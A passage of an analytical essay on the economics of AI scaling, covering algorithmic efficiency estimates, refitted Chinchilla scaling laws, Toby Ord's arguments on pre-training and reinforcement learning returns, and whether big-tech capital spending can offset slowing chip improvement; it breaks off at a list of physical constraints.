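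These gains also don't accumulate from one model to the next, because much of the work went into adapting software to V4's new form of attention and its experts. The next unusual design will need similar work. Shan and colleagues describe thousands of engineering hours behind the improvements, and some of the new code was wrong. NVIDIA's serving software was written for vectors of 4,096 numbers, while V4-Pro uses 7,168. NVIDIA's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch, and for more than a week the default settings could produce corrupted text without crashing.

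Fu thinks AI agents can already do some of this work, though according to Together AI's summary, a person guides them. On The MAD Podcast, he compared managing agents to managing interns, who need clear context and small tasks. This is an expert's impression, not a measurement. If he's right, agents would probably help most with new models and with chips whose software is immature, where much of the easy work remains. They would help developers get closer to a chip's peak performance sooner, but they wouldn't raise that peak.

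Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, makes a much larger claim in *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He argues that improving the model, the software and the chip together can turn several twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That takes nearly seven doublings, and some of them come from new chips, so the figure isn't an estimate of what existing chips could do.

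### The lag between chips and models

Fu calls today's models a lagging indicator, because they don't yet reflect hardware that developers have already paid for. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs in about 54 days. At the same utilization, a cluster of 100,000 GB200s could do the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic in about 11 hours. Training a model on such a cluster for two months would take over a hundred times as much compute as training V3 did.

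That is a strong reason not to infer a limit to AI from the models of December 2025. But the example reflects spending more than GPU progress, because most of the increase comes from having 49 times as many chips, and only a factor of 2.5 comes from each chip being faster.

The lag also shrinks as developers start using new chips. Most spending on AI chips in late 2025 went to Blackwell, so developers had many of these chips for training in 2026. Even if closing the lag brings another year or two of better models, Dettmers could accept that, since he thinks scaling could continue for about that long.

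### Falling prices for the same performance

Utilization can't exceed 100%, but there is no such simple cap on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less computation a better method needs for the same result. One way to estimate it is to look at what users pay. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and worked out what it cost to run each model on a benchmark, including any long reasoning. They then fitted the equation

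log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

The β₁ term corrects for how well each model scores, so β₂ measures how the price of the same performance changes over time. If β₂ were −1.6 a year, the price would fall each year to e^−1.6, or about a fifth, of its previous level.

Among models with the best performance for their price, the price of achieving a given score on science and mathematics tests fell five- to tenfold a year. Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and from companies accepting lower profits. To exclude changes in profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can offer, so competition keeps prices close to costs. After also adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, they attribute a threefold reduction a year to more efficient algorithms.

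That estimate includes faster serving software as well as better models, so multiplying it by the speedups SemiAnalysis measured would count some gains twice. The rate also varied widely with quality. On the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Falling prices haven't made the best results cheaper to obtain. The total cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Developers and users have used the savings to get better results. This supports both Fu's view that efficiency is improving quickly and Dettmers's view that each advance at the frontier remains expensive.

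### Better training methods and the role of scale

For training, the best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models in 2024. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.83 a year, or about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If that trend continued, better methods would reduce the cost of training much faster than better chips, whose performance per dollar rose about 49% a year in Epoch AI's data. A December 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues was higher, at a factor of about six a year, but it ranged from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

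These estimates compare models that differ in many ways. Later models used both better methods and more compute, and the two effects are hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the 22,000 figure by about a factor of ten. Gundlach and colleagues instead tested the methods directly.

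They started with a small modern transformer and replaced its components with older versions one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared it with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer, which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Together, the tested improvements, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7, because some improvements partly overlap. This is also a reason to be careful about multiplying twofold gains, as Patel does.

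A 7.9-fold gain is far less than a 22,000-fold one. The total rises to about 76-fold with estimates from other research for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to scale, because their tests used little compute and some improvements save far more compute in large training runs.

The transformer is the main example. At a fairly high error, which small models can reach, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a lower error, it needed 29 times as much. In both designs, the reducible part of the error falls as a power of training compute C, as C^−a for the LSTM and C^−b for the transformer, with b larger than a. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer needs compute proportional to C^(a/b). The factor it saves is therefore

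f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

Since b is larger than a, the saving keeps growing with compute.

The other improvement that depends on scale is a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and showed that model and data should grow in equal proportion. The difference between the two approaches hardly matters for small training runs but grows with the size of the run.

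Extended to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the results look like this:

| Improvement | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× |
| Dividing compute better between model and data | 3.7× |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the total. Ho and colleagues found 22,000, which is 6.5 times as large as 3,360. The difference might come from better data, improvements that nobody tested, or errors in the extrapolation.

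The extrapolation is the weakest part. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and small errors in the exponents a and b grow into large errors over so many orders of magnitude. Researchers have also put much more effort into tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the transformer's advantage already grows with scale within the range of the experiments, so that finding doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

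### Why better methods depend on more compute

If most of the gains depend on scale, part of what looks like steady invention comes from larger training runs. The compute used for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, the compute saving from using a modern mixture-of-experts transformer instead of an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, even if nobody invents anything new. These rates imply that the saving grows roughly as C^0.35, where C is training compute, so a thousand times more compute makes it about 11 times larger.

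The same model has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, so the rate of progress measured against that transformer is zero. Both rates are correct, but only the second shows how much a developer who already uses transformers would gain. A forecast may count some of the same improvement twice if it assumes larger training runs and then adds a historical rate of algorithmic progress measured against old models.

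This weakens the argument that better methods could replace better hardware. If training compute stopped growing, developers would keep the savings they already have, but the savings that grow with scale would stop increasing. The improvements that don't depend on scale totaled a factor of 2.6 over 11 years, or 9% a year. Including the uncertain estimates for data and tokenization raises that to about 26% a year, which is still slower than chips have improved recently.

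Those rates may underestimate future progress. The study only covers methods up to 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought an improvement equivalent to ten times as much pre-training compute, though they also use more compute to produce each answer. DeepSeek-V4's savings on long texts also came after 2023. A design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM would make those rates far too low, so Dettmers's argument depends heavily on his claim that no such design exists.

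Finding such a design may take a lot of compute. A method that scales better can look no better than the existing one in a small experiment, or even worse, and show its advantage only in a large run. A developer without spare capacity might therefore discard it. If chips stalled and money, energy or chip production also limited the size of training runs, researchers would find fewer of these methods and gain less from the ones they had. Stalled chips alone wouldn't have this effect, because developers could keep increasing compute by buying more chips.

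## Why steady gains need exponentially growing compute

Dettmers's third claim is that linear progress needs exponential resources, and how much more compute developers need depends on whether this is true. He gives particle physics as an example, but there is better evidence for language models, because researchers have measured how their prediction error falls as training compute grows.

### How prediction error falls with compute

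Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a probability of 14% means a loss of about 1.97. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, "She opened the" could continue with "door", "letter" or many other words. The second and third terms are the extra error from the model's limited size and limited data, and their sum is the reducible error.

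The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for this formula were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. Its constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained their own model, Chinchilla, on 20. The new constants agree with Chinchilla:

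L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

From this one can work out how the reducible error falls if a developer always divides compute in the best way:

1. Training takes about C = 6ND operations. With a fixed budget, doubling the model means halving the data.
2. Replacing D with C/6N and setting the derivative to zero gives the best division, αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The two terms therefore always shrink in proportion to each other.
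3. Solving for N and D gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)). Because α and β are almost equal, both exponents are close to one half, and the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes with the budget, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also derives.
4. Putting these back into the formula gives L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or C^−0.178.

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible error by about a third. Halving that error takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49, times the compute. The table starts from Chinchilla's compute budget and halves the reducible error twice.

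| Training compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10^23 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 2.8 × 10^25 | 530 billion | 8.8 trillion | 0.079 | 1.896 |
| 1.4 × 10^27 | 3.9 trillion | 59 trillion | 0.039 | 1.857 |

The figure of 49 is imprecise. Moving both exponents up or down by one standard error gives anything from 40 to 61, and the original constants give 88. The last two rows also go far beyond the largest model in the fit, which had 16 billion parameters. *Skaling* (2026) tests a revised formula that mostly predicts larger runs better. On one dataset, its error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the older formula's when both used only some of the runs, but nearly the same when both used all of them. Even with these uncertainties, each further halving takes many times more compute than the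 last.

Developers often train on more data per parameter than the formula recommends. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest error from a fixed training budget, and a smaller model takes less compute to run afterwards. By the refitted formula, a model half the size of the one in the first row could reach the same error with 2.5 times the data. It would take about 26% more compute to train, but only half as much to produce each token.

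This formula doesn't include the crowding of resources, which is Dettmers's own explanation for his rule. It counts operations, regardless of how hard it was to bring the GPUs together. If crowding also makes each operation more expensive, costs will rise even faster than compute.

### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, makes a similar argument in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He starts from OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, in which the loss falls as C^−0.05, where C is compute. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 took 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord described this as the compute needed to halve the error "that's remaining".

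That phrase could easily be taken to mean the reducible error, which takes 49 times as much compute to halve, not a million times. The 2020 law has no floor, so it implies that all error is removable. Under the later formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total error of 1.974, because 1.817 of it would always remain. A constant floor also bends the loss curve away from a straight line on a logarithmic chart, even if the reducible error follows a power law exactly. Ord notes this bend in Chinchilla's curve, but he takes it to mean that the scaling is even worse than a power law.

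Ord's main point still holds after these corrections. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most areas of life, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources, and computer scientists usually see such growth as a sign of brute force. Ord calls this a paradox because AI has improved impressively over time but unimpressively for the resources it used. He thinks scaling excited people such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei because there was so much room to raise spending. A company could afford runs thousands of times larger than any before and use the scaling laws to predict roughly what it would get.

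Ord thinks a much more efficient way of learning may exist, since people learn without reading the whole internet, and that it could bring a sudden jump in capability. Dettmers thinks the transformer leaves little room for such an improvement. Ord is less optimistic about past research, which he says has reduced the compute needed for each level of quality but hasn't slowed how quickly that compute grows as quality rises. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest an exception, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute.

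### What "linear" refers to

Dettmers doesn't specify the scale on which progress is linear, and his rule holds on some scales but not on others.

If each step of progress removes the same amount of reducible error, the compute required grows faster than exponentially. Going from 0.16 to 0.12 takes 5 times the compute, from 0.12 to 0.08 takes 10 times, and from 0.08 to 0.04 takes 49 times. The next step, to zero, is impossible. Dettmers's rule therefore underestimates the compute needed for this kind of progress. The rule is exactly right if each step halves the error, because every halving takes the same multiple of compute.

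The result is more favourable if progress is measured by the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, as the research organization METR does. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of finishing 138 steps. If the error rate per step fell in proportion to the reducible error, adding those 69 steps would multiply the compute needed by 49, adding the next 69 would multiply it by 10, and the 69 after that by 5. Compute would still rise steeply, but more slowly than exponentially. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has shown that errors per step fall this way, and real agents can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes.

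Benchmark scores fit the rule well in the middle of their range. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show scores on a mathematics contest rising in nearly a straight line as compute grows exponentially. The line has to flatten eventually because scores can't go above 100%.

A small fall in error can also come with a large change in what a model can do. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used about the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. By the refitted formula, Chinchilla's better split between parameters and tokens lowers total error by only 1.3%, from 2.000 to 1.974. But Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points higher than Gopher and with almost a fifth fewer wrong answers.

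The reducible error fell by 14% between the two models, which would otherwise have taken about 2.3 times the compute. That makes the jump on MMLU less surprising, though it is still large. The jump is probably large because the loss averages over every token, including many that any decent model can predict, while an exam tests the few that depend on knowledge. This is one comparison, so it can't give a general rate for converting loss into test scores.

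Economic value is the measure of progress that matters most to investors, but it has the least evidence. Ord suggests that financial returns could grow faster than costs even while technical measures improve slowly. For example, an agent that completes half its tasks needs someone to check all its work, while one that completes 99% might replace a whole process. If profits from each model paid for the next, companies could keep scaling until they ran short of power, chips or data. Dettmers argues instead that a "good enough" model usually brings the largest gain in productivity and that slightly better quality adds little. Neither offers measurements, and who is right probably depends on the task.

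### Returns to reinforcement learning

The Chinchilla formula describes pre-training, but developers now also spend a growing share of compute on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores its answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model gets feedback on every token it predicts in pre-training, but here it may get feedback only on the final answer of a 10,000-token solution. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training.

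Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. They show how the model's score rises with reinforcement learning compute and with inference compute, which lets the finished model think for longer. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. Because the reinforcement learning slope is about half as steep, going from 20% to 80% that way would take four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

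To compare both with pre-training, Ord uses earlier estimates that a 100-fold increase in pre-training is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference.

| Improvement | Pre-training | Inference | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 20% to 80% on the mathematics contest | not estimated | 100× | 10,000× |
| One GPT generation, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 100× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

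The last figure combines several rough estimates, so it could be wrong by a large factor.

Developers could still scale up reinforcement learning at first without adding much to total training compute, because they started with so little of it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for it, 3.75% as much compute as pre-training. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase from 1% of pre-training compute raises the total by just 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, as xAI's own chart suggested it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. After that, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute almost tenfold.

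Ord calculates that gaining one more GPT generation from Grok 4 through reinforcement learning would mean replacing each of its 200,000 GPUs with five data centres of the original size and using five years of the world's electricity. He concludes that gains from reinforcement learning that need little compute are nearly over. In the October 2025 version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning from a tenfold increase in compute. In the November version, he allowed for one or two from an increase of 10 or 100 times.

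Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this is a lot to conclude from a few points on company charts. It also objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, though Ord's November version includes a later copy of the chart that confirms the hundredfold range. The stronger objection is that better methods can steepen the slope. If the slope doubled, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would become 100-fold, the same as the increase for inference.

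Some evidence for this comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here, R is the share of attempts that solve a new problem, R₀ is that share at the start, and A is the ceiling R approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, for example, the model gets three quarters of the gain at 3 times C_mid, 90% at 9 times and 99% at 99 times. Early gains take little compute, but beyond some point even exponentially growing compute adds almost nothing.

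Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one long run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. According to Epoch AI's reading of their chart, their combined method, ScaleRL, had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used method from DeepSeek. But these runs used much less compute than o1 or o3, so the largest developers may not get the same gain.

They also found that most changes to the training method only helped a model approach the ceiling faster, but a few raised it. The program that generates answers and the one that updates the model round numbers slightly differently, and reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the mismatch. Calculating the final layer in 32 bits raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Developers therefore can't always save compute by using fewer bits, and a model that seems to have reached its limit may only have reached the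 limit of its training method.

A higher score doesn't always mean a model is more capable in general. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. The most common result was that a model became more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. After training, one model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24.

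There were exceptions. On a planning task that this model rarely solved at first, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. About one response in eight also used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 samples from the original model, although more samples might have revealed it. Cheng and colleagues found that a fitted curve predicts later progress better or worse depending on the training problems and the test. A smooth curve for mathematics is therefore weak evidence about the compute needed for general ability.

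### The cost of thinking for longer

Ord thinks most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning. When he compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude, the reasoning version did somewhat better at the same length, but much better when it wrote about 30 times as many tokens. That makes each answer about 30 times as expensive. A developer can spread the one-time cost of training over all its users, but the extra reasoning has to be paid for with every answer.

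Epoch AI agrees about the initial cost but doubts that it will stay that high. Developers can train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and run them on better software and chips. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that, in general, the cost falls very roughly five to ten times a year.

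At that rate, a result that costs 100 times too much would become affordable in two to three years. In Epoch AI's example, an AI could copy a complex economic model's web interface for $50,000. If the price fell tenfold each year, the same job would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow, because very small models may never become good agents, and models trained to imitate larger ones are often brittle and do better on benchmarks than in real use.

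The reply holds for any fixed level of ability, but Ord is mainly concerned with the best results at each moment, which have stayed expensive. Users who can wait will pay less for the same ability. Better chips account for part of the fall in price, so a plateau would slow it somewhat. If chips improve by 49% a year, prices would still fall quickly without that contribution, by a factor of about 3.4 to 6.7 a year.

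### When better chips cancel the rising cost

Better chips keep the cost of training constant only if performance per dollar grows as fast as training compute. If performance per dollar grows more slowly, the cost rises exponentially, even though chips are still improving.

The figures don't support Dettmers's view that better GPUs used to cancel the growth in compute. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, according to estimates that Ord cites, while the MIT study found that NVIDIA's 16-bit arithmetic per dollar grew by only about 41% a year over the long run. Spending on computation therefore had to grow about 2.8-fold a year (4 / 1.41), less any savings from higher utilization. Even under Huang's law, which ignores prices, GPU performance grows only 2.4-fold a year. Training budgets were already rising quickly before 2025, and better chips accounted for only about a quarter of the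 growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

With a constant budget, progress would always have been slow. If chips' performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, better hardware alone takes almost ten years to provide the 49-fold increase in compute needed to halve the reducible error. Most of the added compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4 came from higher spending.

A complete stall in chips would still make scaling more expensive. To keep compute growing fourfold a year, developers would have to multiply their spending by 4 each year instead of by 2.7. The difference compounds, so after five years the same training run would cost about seven times as much as it would if chips had kept improving.

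## Whether more spending can make up for slower chips

If chips stopped improving, a developer who wanted ten times the compute could still buy ten times as many chips. Dettmers doesn't deny this, but he expects rising costs to end scaling by about the end of 2027. His critics reply that the largest technology companies keep raising their budgets. That reply contains two arguments. The first is that more money buys more chips, so compute grows even if each chip stays the same. The second is that the spending is evidence that larger models still bring returns, because well-informed companies wouldn't otherwise pay hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

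### Four ways to get more compute

Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* writes the compute of a training run as training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilization. The number of chips times their speed equals the money spent on chips times the speed a dollar buys, so

training compute = spending on chips × peak FLOP/s per dollar × run length × utilization

The growth rates multiply in the same way. If spending doubles and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much speed, compute triples.

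Run length and utilization can't grow for long. Better software might double utilization once. A longer run has to start earlier, which commits the developer to chips and methods that others will have improved on by the time it ends. In a simple model Epoch AI has used for this trade-off, each year of waiting lets a developer start with e^g times as much effective compute per day. A run that lasts T years and has to end on a fixed date then delivers total effective compute proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is highest when T = 1/g.

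If each year spending grows 77%, chips improve 49% and methods become three times as efficient, the combined continuous growth rate g is 0.57 + 0.40 + 1.10 = 2.07, and the best length for a training run is about six months. If chips stopped improving, the best length would be about seven months. Because longer runs would add so little, most of the growth in training compute has to come from spending and better chips.

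### What the 2026 budgets buy

After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. By the end of October their combined guidance was $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. They had spent over $515 billion in nine months, including more than $210 billion in the third quarter, so the 77% figure still looks about right. (The total may mix periods, because UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期* reports that Microsoft's $170 billion is for the year ending in June 2027.)

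If price-performance improves by 49% a year, Epoch AI's figure, then spending 77% more each year buys about 2.6 times as much new computing power as the year before (1.77 × 1.49). Without any improvement in price-performance, it buys about 1.8 times as much. A tenfold increase would take about 2.4 years in the first case and 4 years in the second (ln 10 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly factor).

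| Growth in spending | Chips improve 49% a year | Chips stall |
|---|---|---|
| 77% a year, as in 2026 | 2.6× a year, tenfold in 2.4 years | 1.8× a year, tenfold in 4.0 years |
| 23% a year, like the companies' operating cash flow | 1.8× a year, tenfold in 3.8 years | 1.2× a year, tenfold in 11 years |
| None | 1.5× a year, tenfold in 5.8 years | no growth in yearly purchases |

More spending can thus make up for stalled chips, but it would be very expensive. To keep new compute growing 2.6-fold a year, the four companies would have to spend about $1.9 trillion in 2027 and $5.0 trillion in 2028. If chips kept improving at the usual rate, they would need $1.3 trillion and $2.3 trillion.

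The figure of 2.6 is close to the growth in actual sales. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, by an index in Epoch AI's *AI chips* that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If memory bandwidth had become the hard limit that Dettmers describes, we would expect the capacity to run agents to have grown more slowly than arithmetic capacity.

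Capital spending also pays for much besides chips. In the third quarter, about 65% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres. At Microsoft, about 75% of capital spending went to short-lived equipment such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier. Microsoft's total capital spending rose by about 30%, from roughly $35 billion to $45 billion, while its spending on short-lived equipment almost doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion. A company can increase its compute faster than its budget for a while by shifting spending toward chips, but eventually it needs new buildings to house them.

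### How fast training runs have grown

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) reports that the cost of a training run grew about threefold a year between 2009 and 2022.

Fivefold growth is nearly twice as fast as the 2.6-fold growth in new computing power. Leading developers could manage it for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If their share started at 25% in mid-2025 and grew 1.9-fold a year, they would be using every AI chip in the world by about autumn 2027, and their compute could then grow no faster than the world total.

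Extrapolating Anthropic's spending gives a similar date. The company's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $640 billion a year, not far below what the four largest buyers together plan to spend in 2026.

Larger budgets haven't always gone into larger training runs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year, because OpenAI had focused more on the later stages of training a smaller model. That fits Dettmers's view that research can achieve more than scale. It also fits Ord's point that developers could at first expand reinforcement learning cheaply. If Ord's point explains the drop, GPT-5 reflects a pause in the growth of training runs and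 doesn't show that larger runs had stopped helping.

Nobody outside the companies can check which is right for 2026. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and developers of the leading closed models haven't disclosed enough for comparable estimates of newer ones. The best indirect evidence is Epoch AI's finding that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Developers therefore have the hardware for much larger runs, though they may not have used it for them.

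### When the money runs out

At 77% growth, the four companies would spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027, which looks possible. Fitzgerald considers a combined trillion dollars likely, since Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026 and Google "significantly" more. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America's estimate for the large cloud companies goes up to $1.163 trillion. *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, an analysis on the German investor site Aktiencheck, reports that NVIDIA's Colette Kress predicted about $1.3 trillion for the five largest. NVIDIA sells the chips, so it has an interest in high forecasts.

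The $2.3 trillion for 2028 is much less plausible. Bank of America expects spending in 2027 to exceed the companies' operating cash flow by about $163 billion, which implies a cash flow of about $1 trillion. Epoch AI found that this cash flow grew about 23% a year from 2023 to early 2026, while cash capital spending grew about 70%. Another year of 23% growth would bring the cash flow to about $1.2 trillion in 2028, so the companies would have to raise roughly $1 trillion from outside that year.

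By comparison, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. They had sold $121 billion in all of 2025 and an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Bank of America figures cited in scenarica's *The Crossover*. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet also raised $85 billion by selling shares. A trillion dollars in one year would be several times any of these amounts, so financing could plausibly end growth at the 2026 rate in 2028, about a year later than Dettmers expects.

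Faster growth in revenue could postpone the limit, though probably not by much. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48% in a year, and Amazon believes its cloud business can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Even if all the companies' operating cash flow grew 40% in 2028, which is faster than their older businesses are likely to grow, they would still be about $900 billion short.

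The four largest buyers have also used up much of their spare cash. Fitzgerald puts their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, at $62 billion for the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. On Epoch AI's spring trend lines, Alphabet would have gone negative around the start of 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Alphabet's figure included some unusual costs, such as a European Commission fine, but the cash is running down faster than those trends implied.

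These companies can be profitable and still have negative free cash flow while they expand, because they pay for a server when they buy it but subtract its cost from profits over about six years. Investors may eventually stop funding the expansion, however. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on the first trading day after it reported its results.

AI laboratories rent much of their hardware from the large cloud companies, so their financing is a somewhat separate matter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarizes an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, which concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. This doesn't rule out a limit in 2028, because the study is about the near future.

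### What happens if spending levels off

Analysts' forecasts in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* have capital spending by the largest cloud companies rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then leveling off at between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030.

Even so, total compute would keep growing for several years, because companies add each year's chips to the ones they already have. Suppose that chips last six years, as Google assumes for its servers, and that the share of spending on AI chips stays constant. On Vanguard's figures, the companies would have about 4.5 times as much computing power at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026 if chips stalled, and about 12 times as much if chips kept improving by 49% a year. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, using all of that increase for training would cut the reducible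 error by about 23% if chips stalled and about 36% if they kept improving.

The gap between the two cases would widen after 2030. If spending stayed flat, total compute would keep rising with improving chips, but with stalled chips it would stop growing in the early 2030s at less than six times its 2026 level, because every new chip would only replace an old one. Slower chips therefore matter much more once budgets level off than while budgets are growing quickly.

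However, analysts have underestimated this spending before. Their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026). A flat forecast for 2028 to 2030 may reflect caution about distant years more than any known limit on spending.

The size of the economy is a looser limit on spending. Investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks was 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its share before the AI boom. If this investment grew 77% a year and GDP stayed flat, it would reach almost 14% of GDP in early 2030. S&P Global (2026) cites a forecast that five companies will account for 52% of all capital spending by S&P 500 firms in 2028, up from 13% in 2020.

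### Electricity, memory and permits

Dettmers says that further scaling will become physically infeasible. The best-known attempt to calculate when is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study of whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. It considered four constraints:

- the supply of electricity;
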